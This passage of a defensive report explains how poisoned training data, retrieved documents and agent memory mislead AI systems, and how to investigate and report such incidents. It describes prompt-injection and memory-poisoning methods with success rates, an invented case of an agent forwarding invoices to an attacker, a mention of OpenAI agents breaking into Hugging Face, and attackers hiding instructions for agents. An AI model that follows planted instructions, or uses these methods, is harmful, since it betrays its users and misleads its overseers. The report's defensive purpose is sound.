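Finding a malicious example does not prove that the model learned from it. A filter may have removed the example before training, or the model may have seen it too few times for it to have any effect. Bieringer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove exactly what caused a model's behaviour, since the cause could also be in reused weights or code. A search that finds nothing malicious doesn't prove safety either, because harmful training data can pass safety screening, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

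Poor data can also look like sabotage. If a model performs badly for one group of people, an attacker may have poisoned that group's examples, or the developer may have collected too few good ones. Bieringer and colleagues say this kind of targeted poisoning is particularly hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault.

The timing of a fault is also weak evidence, because an abrupt change can come from either an attack or drift. The NSA and its partners give a data supplier's switch from miles to kilometres as an example of drift, and such a switch could make a model worse overnight. Investigators could identify the cause much faster from a signed record of the switch than by studying the model's errors.

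Identifying the person responsible is even harder, because a log shows which account changed a file, but someone other than the owner may have been using the account.

### How to state confidence

A single confidence rating for a whole report would hide these differences. Larkfield should rate each claim separately and give its evidence. Suppose it has compared its file with the maintainers' earlier copy but hasn't yet retrained its model:

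| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The file changed between 2 and 9 March | Different hashes | Confirmed |
| The change affected 240 records | Comparison with the earlier copy | Confirmed |
| Someone made the change on purpose | All 240 answers lead to the same false page | Almost certain |
| The model learned the false page from these records | The model's answers match them | Likely |
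| The maintainer made the change | A login with the maintainer's password | Unknown |

Larkfield should define terms such as "likely", for example as a probability of at least 70%. If a claim relies on a detection tool, the report should name the tool and its version, and give its known rates of misses and false alarms and the kind of attack used to measure them. SAGE's results on small pictures, for instance, are weak evidence of how many altered customer questions it would find.

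The report should also say what Larkfield didn't check and why. "We found no other altered records" means much more if the company compared all 400,000 records with an earlier copy than if someone read 100 of them. Larkfield might later retrain the model ten times without the 240 records. If none of the retrained models produces the false page and the comparison models still do, the company can change "likely" to "almost certain" in a follow-up report.

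## What changes when an AI agent reads the poisoned data?

A chatbot with sound training can still give out a false payment address if it fetches a web page that contains one. AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, read a lot of material as they work, including web pages, emails, company documents and their own stored notes. An attacker who can change any of this material may be able to steer the agent without altering its weights.

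### Poisoned documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents to help a model answer a question. It converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and fetches the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. A poisoned document therefore has to match the question closely enough to be fetched, and then lead the model to the attacker's answer.

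Zou and others tested this in a 2025 attack called PoisonedRAG. According to *TRIS* (2026), planting five documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. In the simplest version, each document repeated the expected question and then gave the false information.

Many such attacks become much weaker in realistic systems, as Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found. These systems usually cut documents into chunks and use a second model, called a reranker, to choose the chunks that best answer the question. Cutting a poisoned document can separate the part that matches the question from the part with the false answer. The researchers measured how much of the match survives:

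retention = similarity of the best chunk to the question / similarity of the whole document to the question

Rerankers reliably selected a chunk only if its retention was at least about 0.7. With the smallest chunks, PoisonedRAG's documents had a median retention of 0.319, and all were below this threshold. The researchers then wrote documents in which each chunk made sense by itself. These had a median retention of 0.807 and only 7% were below the threshold, so chunking is a weak defence against an attacker who expects it.

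### Thirteen words on a popular page

PoisonedRAG's attacker needs a way to add documents to the collection. On the open web, posting a comment may be enough. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents. Differently worded questions on the same topic often led the agents to the same Reddit threads and other pages that users can add to.

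For each topic and agent, the researchers chose the user-written page that came up most often. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business, leaving the live page unchanged. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports with the invented name, if retrieved | Reports with the invented name, overall |
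|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but that range comes from the middle column. The invented name appeared in 22–37% of all reports.

The subject made a big difference. When STORM retrieved the altered page, it always named the invented roadside-assistance service and never the invented cryptocurrency.

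All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the researchers chose topics on which people often rely on other users' advice. They did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant posting false text on the live web. Commercial agents may differ widely in their exposure, since user-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI's.

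Filters that look for unnatural text failed because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments. Blocking user-written sites stopped the attack, and the average quality score of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that blocking still makes reports worse, and warn that the score may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. Even so, blocking seems reasonable when a wrong recommendation could injure someone.

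After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of forums on medical supplements said people were already attempting such attacks. The researchers then simulated one with 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

### When the agent stores the poison

Many agents have a memory so that users don't have to repeat themselves. At the end of a session, software saves facts or a summary. In later sessions, it looks up relevant entries and adds them to the user's request. If an instruction hidden in an email is saved to memory, it can affect the agent's work long after the session in which the agent read the email.

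In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested the steps of such an attack separately. They hid instructions in 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, to make assistants store a false memory about the user. The memory concerned the user's beliefs or preferences in 500 cases and how an agent should act in 200. They then tested whether later sessions retrieved false memories and whether the model followed them. The table gives percentages for assistants that write their own memories.

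| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a false instruction for actions | Followed such an instruction in a related task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored instructions to take actions, but it followed 60% of those that the researchers placed in its memory. Agents retrieved the false memory in at least 90% of sessions on related subjects and at most 18% of sessions on unrelated ones. With all the steps combined, attacks on an agent's actions in related tasks succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time, depending on the model.

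The attack also worked in 24 of 25 attempts on the live versions of both ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers chose these attempts from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that such attacks carry over to real products, but not how often a new one would work.

Warnings in the assistant's standing instructions helped some models much more than others. One carefully tuned warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences or beliefs from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attackers adapted their text to the warning.

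### Copies of the poison

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single poisoned message through a series of tasks. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 93 series of 3 to 35 tasks in office work, banking, travel or messaging, with one task per session. In the first session, the researchers added the attacker's text to one tool result and did not intervene again. They compared five memory systems and two versions of the text, one plain and the other refined by a language model through trial and error. The results are in per cent.

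| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the plain text | Later tasks affected, plain text | Later tasks affected, refined text | Series affected at least once, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions, so it often retrieves the poison with them. Graphiti returns short facts instead. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the poison word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it. An investigator who finds malicious text in a memory store therefore still has to check whether any session retrieved it.

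Poison can also spread within an agent's memory. When the agent follows a poisoned entry, the software may save a record of what the agent did, and that record repeats the instruction. With the refined text, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included these copies, depending on the memory system.

A well-filled memory offers some protection. In a harder test, the researchers mixed tasks from all four areas and first loaded about 48 ordinary conversations into the memory. The poison then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But with Memora, it still affected 45% of the series at least once. Reducing what an agent stores and retrieves may also help, but it can hurt performance on long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the settings that improve this performance also give memory poisoning more opportunities.

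Advertisers are already trying to exploit agents' memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) described companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button opens an AI assistant with a prompt that tells it, for example, to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but it is unclear how many assistants stored the instructions. Microsoft classifies the technique under AML.T0080 and AML.T0051 in MITRE ATLAS.

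### An invented case in four steps

Yang and colleagues describe an email that presents an instruction to forward invoices as the user's own preference. The following invented case extends that example over several months.

| Date | Event | Relevant memory entries afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The owner of a small firm asks her agent to summarise her emails. One of them states that she wants copies of all invoices sent to a bookkeeper, whose address belongs to the attacker. | The false preference |
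| 20 March | She asks the agent to invoice a customer. It retrieves the preference and also sends the attacker a copy. | The false preference and a summary of this session |
| 14 April | She has noticed the odd preference and deleted it. The agent retrieves the March summary, which mentions the copy, and sends the attacker another invoice. | Summaries of both sessions |
| 21 September | A customer receives a fake payment demand that quotes the April invoice, and the firm starts to investigate. | Summaries of both sessions |

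Nothing suspicious happened on 2 March, because the agent had no invoice to send. The owner later found and deleted the original poisoned data, but the attack continued because the software had saved the agent's own behaviour as a precedent.

### How the repair and the evidence differ

| | Poisoned training data | Poisoned document | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the poison's effect | The model's weights | The text that the system fetches | Stored entries and their copies |
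| People affected | Potentially all users of the model | Anyone whose question retrieves the document | One user, or a group that shares the memory |
| Duration | As long as the model is in use | Until the system stops retrieving the document | Until someone deletes every copy |
| Repair | Retrain or replace the model | Remove or block the document | Delete the entries or restore an earlier memory |
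| Best evidence | Dataset versions and training logs | Retrieval logs and a saved copy of the document | A history of every change to the memory |

Poison that enters after training is much easier to remove than poisoned training data, although removing it doesn't undo an invoice the agent has already sent. It is also easier to test whether the poison caused the agent's behavior. The firm could run the April task ten times with the March summary in the memory and ten times without it. If the agent sends the extra copy only when the summary is there, the summary is almost certainly the cause. The same kind of test on training data takes several new training runs.

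Evidence can disappear faster when an agent reads poisoned data than when a model is trained on it. A site owner can edit a page after the agent has read it, and many systems discard the model's context (all the text it received for a task) when the task ends. Investigators of a poisoned training set may still find the old files in storage.

These attacks may also suit criminals better than poisoning a training set, because the feedback is quicker. Someone who posts a comment can use the same search engine as the agent to check whether the page appears in the results.

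### What a report on a compromised agent needs

The reporting scheme by Bieringer and colleagues has fields for a model's data, weights, code and system prompt, but none for its memory or the actions it took through tools. Pustozerova and colleagues used input from 23 experts in universities and industry to list what an incident report should add. The table groups the main items on their list and applies them to the invoice case.

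| Information | Invoice case |
|---|---|
| Message history | The owner's requests and the agent's replies |
| Context and reasoning | All the text the model received, including the email of 2 March, and any reasoning it wrote |
| Memory reads and writes | The entries that the software saved, retrieved or deleted in each session |
| Provenance of outside data | The email's sender and arrival time, and a saved copy |
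| Intended autonomy | The agent may send invoices without approval |
| Actual autonomy | Nobody approved either copy |
| Tools | Access to email and accounts, and the exact commands, including every recipient |
| Identity and delegation | The owner gave the task, and the agent used her email account |
| Communication between agents | None, as there was only one agent |

The list separates what an agent may do from what it did because the two can differ greatly. If an agent writes code that would expose private data and a person approves it, the firm should find out why the reviewer missed the problem. If the agent ran the code without approval, the firm should consider requiring it. Likewise, a record of the agent's available tools shows what could have gone wrong, but finding out what did go wrong requires the commands it ran.

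An attack is harder to trace when one agent passes a task to another. If the owner's agent had used a separate agent to send emails, the sending agent's log would show a normal request from a trusted source. Investigators would have to follow the request back through the first agent to the memory entry and the original email. An incident can also arise from how several agents interact, even when each works as designed.

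An agent's memory needs more detailed records than most other data. A version number is enough for a reference collection that the agent can't change. If the agent can write to the collection, Pustozerova and colleagues want its full contents recorded, along with a tamper-resistant log of changes.

Their list also includes the authentication tokens that agents use to log in to tools. A report should identify a token without reproducing it, since anyone who copied a working token could use the tool as the agent. The researchers call the list preliminary, don't report testing it on real incidents, and leave undecided which items should be required. For memory poisoning, the most useful item is probably the source of each memory entry, because without it investigators can't trace the agent's action back to the attacker's text.

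### A framework for accidents as well as attacks

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) approach incident reports by asking what caused the incident, using methods from fields such as aviation. They look for three kinds of cause: system factors, such as training data and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the task and the information the agent received; and "cognitive errors", which are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term "cognitive" does not imply that agents think like people.

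In the invoice case, the system factor is memory software that saves a claim from an email as the owner's preference. The contextual factor is the malicious email, and the cognitive error is that the model treats a stranger's instruction as the owner's. The first could be fixed by changing what the software saves, the second by filtering emails, and the third by training the model to tell the owner's instructions from a stranger's.

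Pustozerova and colleagues say this framework focuses on non-security incidents. That fits many of its examples, such as a coding agent that misunderstands how subscriptions work. But the framework also covers poisoned data, and its main case study is EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The more important difference is in the records. The newer list adds memory reads and writes, delegation chains, trust boundaries, and messages between agents. Ezell and colleagues give more attention to reproducing the incident, asking for the exact model version, the random seed and other settings, a log of recent system changes, and a secure way for investigators to use the model. A firm would need those details to rerun the April task.

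They also separate what goes into a report from what the developer stores in case investigators ask for it. The report contains redacted logs and basic facts about the tools, while the developer keeps the full logs. This makes the long list from the 23 experts more manageable, because most of the items could stay in storage.

### How long to keep the logs

Full logs of the invoicing agent would contain customers' names, prices, bank details and the owner's private emails. They would help an investigator, but also anyone who stole them. European privacy law also requires companies to limit the personal data they keep. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Under a 30-day limit, the record of the 2 March email would have disappeared by the time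 the agent sent the April invoice.

The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the Act does not explicitly require them to cover tool commands, memory writes or delegation, and six months may be too short for a slow attack. In the invoice case, the firm could have deleted the logs of both March sessions by 21 September, leaving only the log of the April session, in which the agent seems to follow an established routine.

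The six-month rule applies only to high-risk systems, which probably would not include a small firm's invoicing agent. The EU has also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including this rule, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

A longer fixed period would help, but some poison stays hidden for much longer. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who created hundreds of false articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade. Few companies could justify keeping everyone's emails for that long.

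A better solution is to keep different records for different periods. Full logs could expire after six months or a year, but a short record of each memory entry's origin should last as long as the entry or any copy of it. This record would contain the date, the source, a hash of the source text, and the earlier entries the agent had retrieved in the same session. In September, the firm could then trace the April invoice back to the March summary, the deleted preference, and finally the email. If the email was still in the owner's inbox, the firm could use the hash to confirm that it was the same one.

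Origin records take up little space. Suppose an agent processes a million tokens a day, or about 4 megabytes of text, and saves 20 memory entries. Storing the full text for six months would take about 730 megabytes, while the origin records, at 300 bytes each, would take about 2 megabytes a year. The records would still contain some personal data, such as the sender's address, but far less than the emails themselves.

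The agent should not be able to change any of these logs, since an attacker who controls the agent could use it to hide the attack. Investigators also need to be careful when they use AI to search the logs, because the logs contain the poisoned email. The agent they use for this should have no long-term memory and no tools that can send data out.

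## Who must report, to whom, and what may stay secret?

A company may have no duty to report an attack, even if it has good records of it. Laws on AI incidents mostly apply after serious harm, and the new technical standards describe what a report contains but not who must file one. A company that wants to warn others anyway must decide how much to reveal, since details that help defenders can also help attackers or expose customers.

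### ETSI's directory and its common form

ETSI published the first two parts of TS 104 158, a specification for AI incident reports, in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a directory of places where people share information about incidents, not a database of the incidents themselves. Anyone can keep a copy of the directory on their own server and synchronise it with other copies, and a closed group can run a private one. ETSI took the design from GCVE, a decentralised system for numbering software vulnerabilities.

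Each directory entry has five mandatory fields: the format version, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. The resource can be another directory, a technical specification, a collection of reports, or supplementary information such as an AI bill of materials. An optional field describes who has access. If it is blank, the resource is public. The maintainers of HelpTalk, the invented dataset of customer questions, could list a public file of known bad hashes and a members-only file of the altered examples.

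ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) contains the form for reporting a single incident. It has 30 fields, which are the OECD's 29 criteria plus a version number. Only the version number and the seven criteria that the OECD requires are mandatory. Those seven include the submitter's details, the severity and the type of harm. The date and the name of the AI system are optional.

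As on the OECD's form, training data gets only one optional entry, with room for an explanation. The form has no separate place for a dataset's name, version or hash.

The form is also awkward for reporting poisoning that has harmed nobody. The reporter can choose "hazard" as the severity but must still enter a type of harm. The written specification allows free text there, such as "none so far", but the machine-readable version lists only eight types, so software that enforced the list would reject that answer. As printed, the machine-readable version is also missing several commas, so a program could not read it without corrections.

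Reporters also cannot mark individual answers as confidential. A company that wanted to show different details to different readers would have to file separate reports in separate repositories. Each report includes the submitter's name and physical address, so it cannot be anonymous unless the repository later removes them.

While preparing the specification, ETSI found that AI safety and AI security need different information. Fields about an attack would naturally go in a planned Part 3, the "Security Container". In June 2026, ETSI's *TC SAI* committee page listed Parts 1 and 2 but not Part 3, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Neither published part describes what Part 3 will contain.

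### An international standard in draft

The OECD has also asked the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn its criteria into a standard. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides by the project's editor, Garris, for a NIST workshop in May 2026, describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of 19 October 2027. The elements may change, because the draft has to go through three more draft stages.

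The draft defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", and a note adds that this includes near misses. Under that definition, poisoned images that a company deletes before training could count. The original proposal, described in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, also did not exclude incidents without harm. However, the largest group of elements describes the harm, and Garris presents the standard as a complement to security schemes such as CVE and MITRE ATLAS. Security staff would still need another format to describe the attack itself.

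Laws and contracts have to determine who must report an incident, when, and to whom, because the standard will not specify this.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The table shows the main EU and Californian duties that could apply to an attack on an AI system.

| Rule | Who reports, and after what | Deadline | Recipient | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, after a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | What went wrong and the likely cause, then the findings and repair |
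| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, after a serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible repairs |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Providers of such models that have signed the code, after a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As for Article 55 | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response and root cause |
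| EU NIS2 directive, Article 23 | Organisations in covered sectors, after a significant security incident | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice; a month after that for a final report | National response team or authority | Severity, impact and signs of compromise, then cause and repair |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, after a "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority if the risk is imminent | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |

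The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it finds a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadlines in the table, which run from when it learns of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first. A business that only uses the system must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

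The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A provider that found a backdoor and immediately overwrote the model with a retrained one could break this rule. It can avoid this by switching the model off and keeping an exact copy.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendments delay many duties for high-risk systems and give the AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Under the new rules, a provider that builds a system on its own general-purpose model may have to report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

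Pustozerova and colleagues say Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. The main requirements for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by another. A provider might therefore have to report an incident before the Act requires the logs that would explain it. It is unclear how many systems count as high-risk before those dates, because the definition is in the same chapter as the postponed requirements.

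Article 55 covers only the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply. Its five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches covers theft of a model's weights. Signatories must also describe patterns connected with an incident, which can include near misses, but a near miss alone does not require a report.

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. Its reporting threshold suits data poisoning better than the AI Act's, because an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The 72-hour notice must include any available indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other defenders can search for.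 The hash of a poisoned file would qualify, although the directive doesn't mention training data.

California's law covers attacks on models more narrowly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, stealing or changing a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The other triggers are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The last requires no harm but excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a start date of 1 January 2027.

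The US has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, though cybersecurity rules may cover some of them. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it would matter to investors. The filing is public and describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and effect on the business. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours and to describe the vulnerabilities that the attacker exploited. That duty takes effect only when CISA issues a final rule, which it postponed to 2026.

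NIST, a US government agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation plan to update existing guidance on responding to cyberattacks to cover attacks on AI. The guidance would not require anyone to report attacks.

### A dispute over the Hugging Face break-in

Lawyers disagree on how far the EU's reporting duties reach. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI filed a serious incident report. The AI Act may not have required it, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) mentions lawyers who think the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

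*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. Even so, a company that privately finds a poisoned file can more easily argue for staying silent than OpenAI could, because in its case no other company has suffered a break-in.

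### Would a harmless poisoned dataset trigger any duty?

The table compares two companies that each find poisoned training data before using it. The first downloaded a public dataset that someone had altered. The second found that an intruder had changed data on its own servers. The table assumes that both are the kind of company each rule covers.

| Rule | Altered public dataset | Intruder on the company's servers |
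|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | No | Perhaps, if the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| NIS2 | Probably not | Yes, if it could cause severe disruption or loss |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| SEC rule | Probably not | Only if it would matter to investors |
| US critical infrastructure law | Probably not | Perhaps, if CISA's rule is in force and the attack is serious enough |

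A break-in can create a duty to report even if the data never reaches a model, because some of these rules treat the break-in itself as an incident. If the poisoned data arrives in an ordinary download, the company has no break-in of its own to report, even though it has information that could protect every other user of the dataset. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that reporting under Article 73 depends on harm, not on whether an attacker compromised the system.

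The AI Act does not necessarily require a report when an attack succeeds and causes harm. In the original HelpTalk case, four customers of the chatbot company Larkfield lost $620 between them. The Act would probably not require a report, because a chatbot that answers questions about orders would not normally be high-risk and $620 is hardly serious harm to property.

Larkfield's contracts may matter more. ETSI notes that duties to share information can come from contracts as well as laws. A shop that buys a chatbot could require its supplier to report any poisoned training data within a few days, whether or not anyone has lost money.

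Regulators could also extend the legal duty to near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that more reports mean more work for companies and authorities, but that minor events can reveal a serious problem when someone looks at them together. In a poisoning attack, for example, ten companies might each find a few strange records and dismiss them, without knowing that all ten used the same dataset.

### Voluntary channels and who reads them

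NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which is formal notice to a government body, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Most warnings about poisoned data would currently have to go through information sharing.

MITRE has run AI Incident Sharing since October 2024. Anyone can submit a report through its website, and MITRE shares anonymised information with a community of member organisations. Organisations that submit reports are considered for membership. Anonymity protects the reporter, but a small team that maintains a dataset may not be a member and could miss a warning about its own files.

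Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. They can speak more freely because outsiders don't see what they share, but neither do most of the people who train models on public datasets. By contrast, anyone can read what the AI Incident Database's editors publish.

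Reports to governments are not necessarily public either. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The summary could show that attacks are increasing, but it would arrive too late and with too little detail to help someone check a dataset.

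The first report of a poisoned dataset should go to the people who host it, because they can take the file down and may know who downloaded it. If an intruder might still control a maintainer's account, as in the HelpTalk case, the reporter should contact someone else, such as the hosting platform's security team.

### Showing the cause without revealing the system

A company can prove part of its case without publishing its own model. Larkfield could fine-tune one copy of a small open model on the altered HelpTalk file and another on the maintainers' earlier version, then publish how often each gives the false payment page. If only the first copy does, the test shows that the altered records can plant the backdoor. Outsiders can repeat it without seeing Larkfield's customer chats, system prompt or weights.

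A failed demonstration would prove much less. Hu, Hu and colleagues found that the same kind of poison worked far more often in their largest model than in their smallest, so a small public model might not learn a backdoor that a larger private model learned. The company should also mix the suspect records with the same kind of clean data as before, because some poison has no visible effect without it.

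If the poisoned dataset is private, the company may have to replace its records with invented ones of the same structure. That protects customers, but outsiders have to trust that the invented records are a fair substitute.

Bieringer and colleagues suggest releasing malicious samples in batches, so that a batch from 20 companies, for example, would not show which company received which sample. But batching delays warnings. With a release every 90 days, a sample found on a random day would wait 45 days on average. HelpTalk's altered file was online for only 28 days, so a warning would often come after other teams had downloaded the file, and perhaps after they had trained on it.

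Larkfield could publish the file's hash immediately and leave the samples for the next batch. Anyone with the file could then recognise it, but the hash would not reveal the trigger to anyone else. The attacker would learn that someone had found the file, but that may be acceptable if the alternative is to let more teams train on it.

### Different details for different readers

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest adjusting what a report reveals according to whether it is for the public, for people who need to reproduce the incident, or for a court. Larkfield could divide its information like this:

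| Reader | What Larkfield could share | What it could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The public | HelpTalk's name, the bad file's hash, the dates and the type of attack | The trigger, the altered records and perhaps its own name |
| HelpTalk's maintainers and known users | Also the trigger and a hash for each altered record | Customer chats and its own model |
| An investigating authority or court | Also the relevant logs, the faulty model and all 240 records | Customer data that has nothing to do with the attack |

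The trigger is the hardest item to classify as public or secret. It works only on models that learned this backdoor, so publishing it becomes much less risky once owners have withdrawn those models. But some owners may not know that their model is affected until they see the trigger. The maintainers could set a date for full publication, which would give owners who were warned privately time to act without keeping the trigger secret indefinitely.

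Aviation shows that companies and staff can have a duty to report without automatic punishment. A 2014 EU regulation provides for both mandatory and voluntary reports and requires authorities to remove identifying details. It also protects people who make honest mistakes, but not those who are grossly negligent or break rules on purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues think a similar approach could support the AI Act's reporting duty. They contrast aviation with the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing intellectual property have contributed to under-reporting.

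AI incident reports are harder to de-identify than airline reports. An airline report can still be useful without the crew's names, but a report on poisoned data is nearly useless without the dataset's name, which sometimes identifies the company because no other company uses that dataset. Few companies train frontier models, so readers could often guess which one filed a report. Sidhu and colleagues add that researchers have recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or combined data.

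A database can avoid identifying details by replacing narrative text with broad categories, as Pustozerova and colleagues recommend. The categories can't be too fine. With eight industries, six types of harm and five countries, there are

8 × 6 × 5 = 240 combinations

If the database has 200 reports, each combination contains fewer than one on average, so many reports would be the only one in their combination. Leaving the country out of the reports reduces the number of combinations to 48, with about four reports in each. That makes companies harder to identify but could also hide a cluster of attacks in one country.

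The database's operator could instead add random noise to the published counts, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular company filed a report. But if the noise typically changes a count by three or four, the counts won't reveal a single report of a new attack. Noisy counts are useful for tracking common attacks over time, but a warning about a new poisoned dataset has to name the dataset.

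### When attackers use the reports

Mandatory reporting can give attackers a new reason to attack, because a rival could cause an incident to force a company to publish logs that reveal trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company stores from what it discloses. A rival would have little to gain if the rule required only a short public notice and made the full logs available to an investigator on request.

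Publishing only combined figures can still reveal who filed a report. Suppose a database shows a category only once it contains at least five reports. Someone who wants to know whether a competitor has reported a poisoned chatbot could file four false reports in that category and wait. If the category appears, at least one other company has filed a report, and in a small market it may be obvious which one. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as several. The database operator can make it harder by checking reporters' identities, even if it never publishes their names.

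False reports can also damage a dataset's reputation or persuade developers to delete good data. A database could mark a warning as unconfirmed until a second party has matched the hash or reproduced the fault. It should still pass urgent warnings to the dataset's maintainers before they are confirmed, because the maintainers can check the file themselves.

An attacker who knows the reporting form can also plan around it. For example, if reports record only an agent's tool commands, the attacker can hide the important step in the agent's memory, and the investigator will receive a report that looks complete but omits the attack.

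Some attackers may hide confidential information in a report so that an accomplice can read it after publication, and longer reports give them more room to do this. Other attackers may hide instructions for an AI agent that processes incoming reports. The receiving organisation should keep attachments separate from the main form, and any agent that reads the attachments should have no access to other companies' reports.
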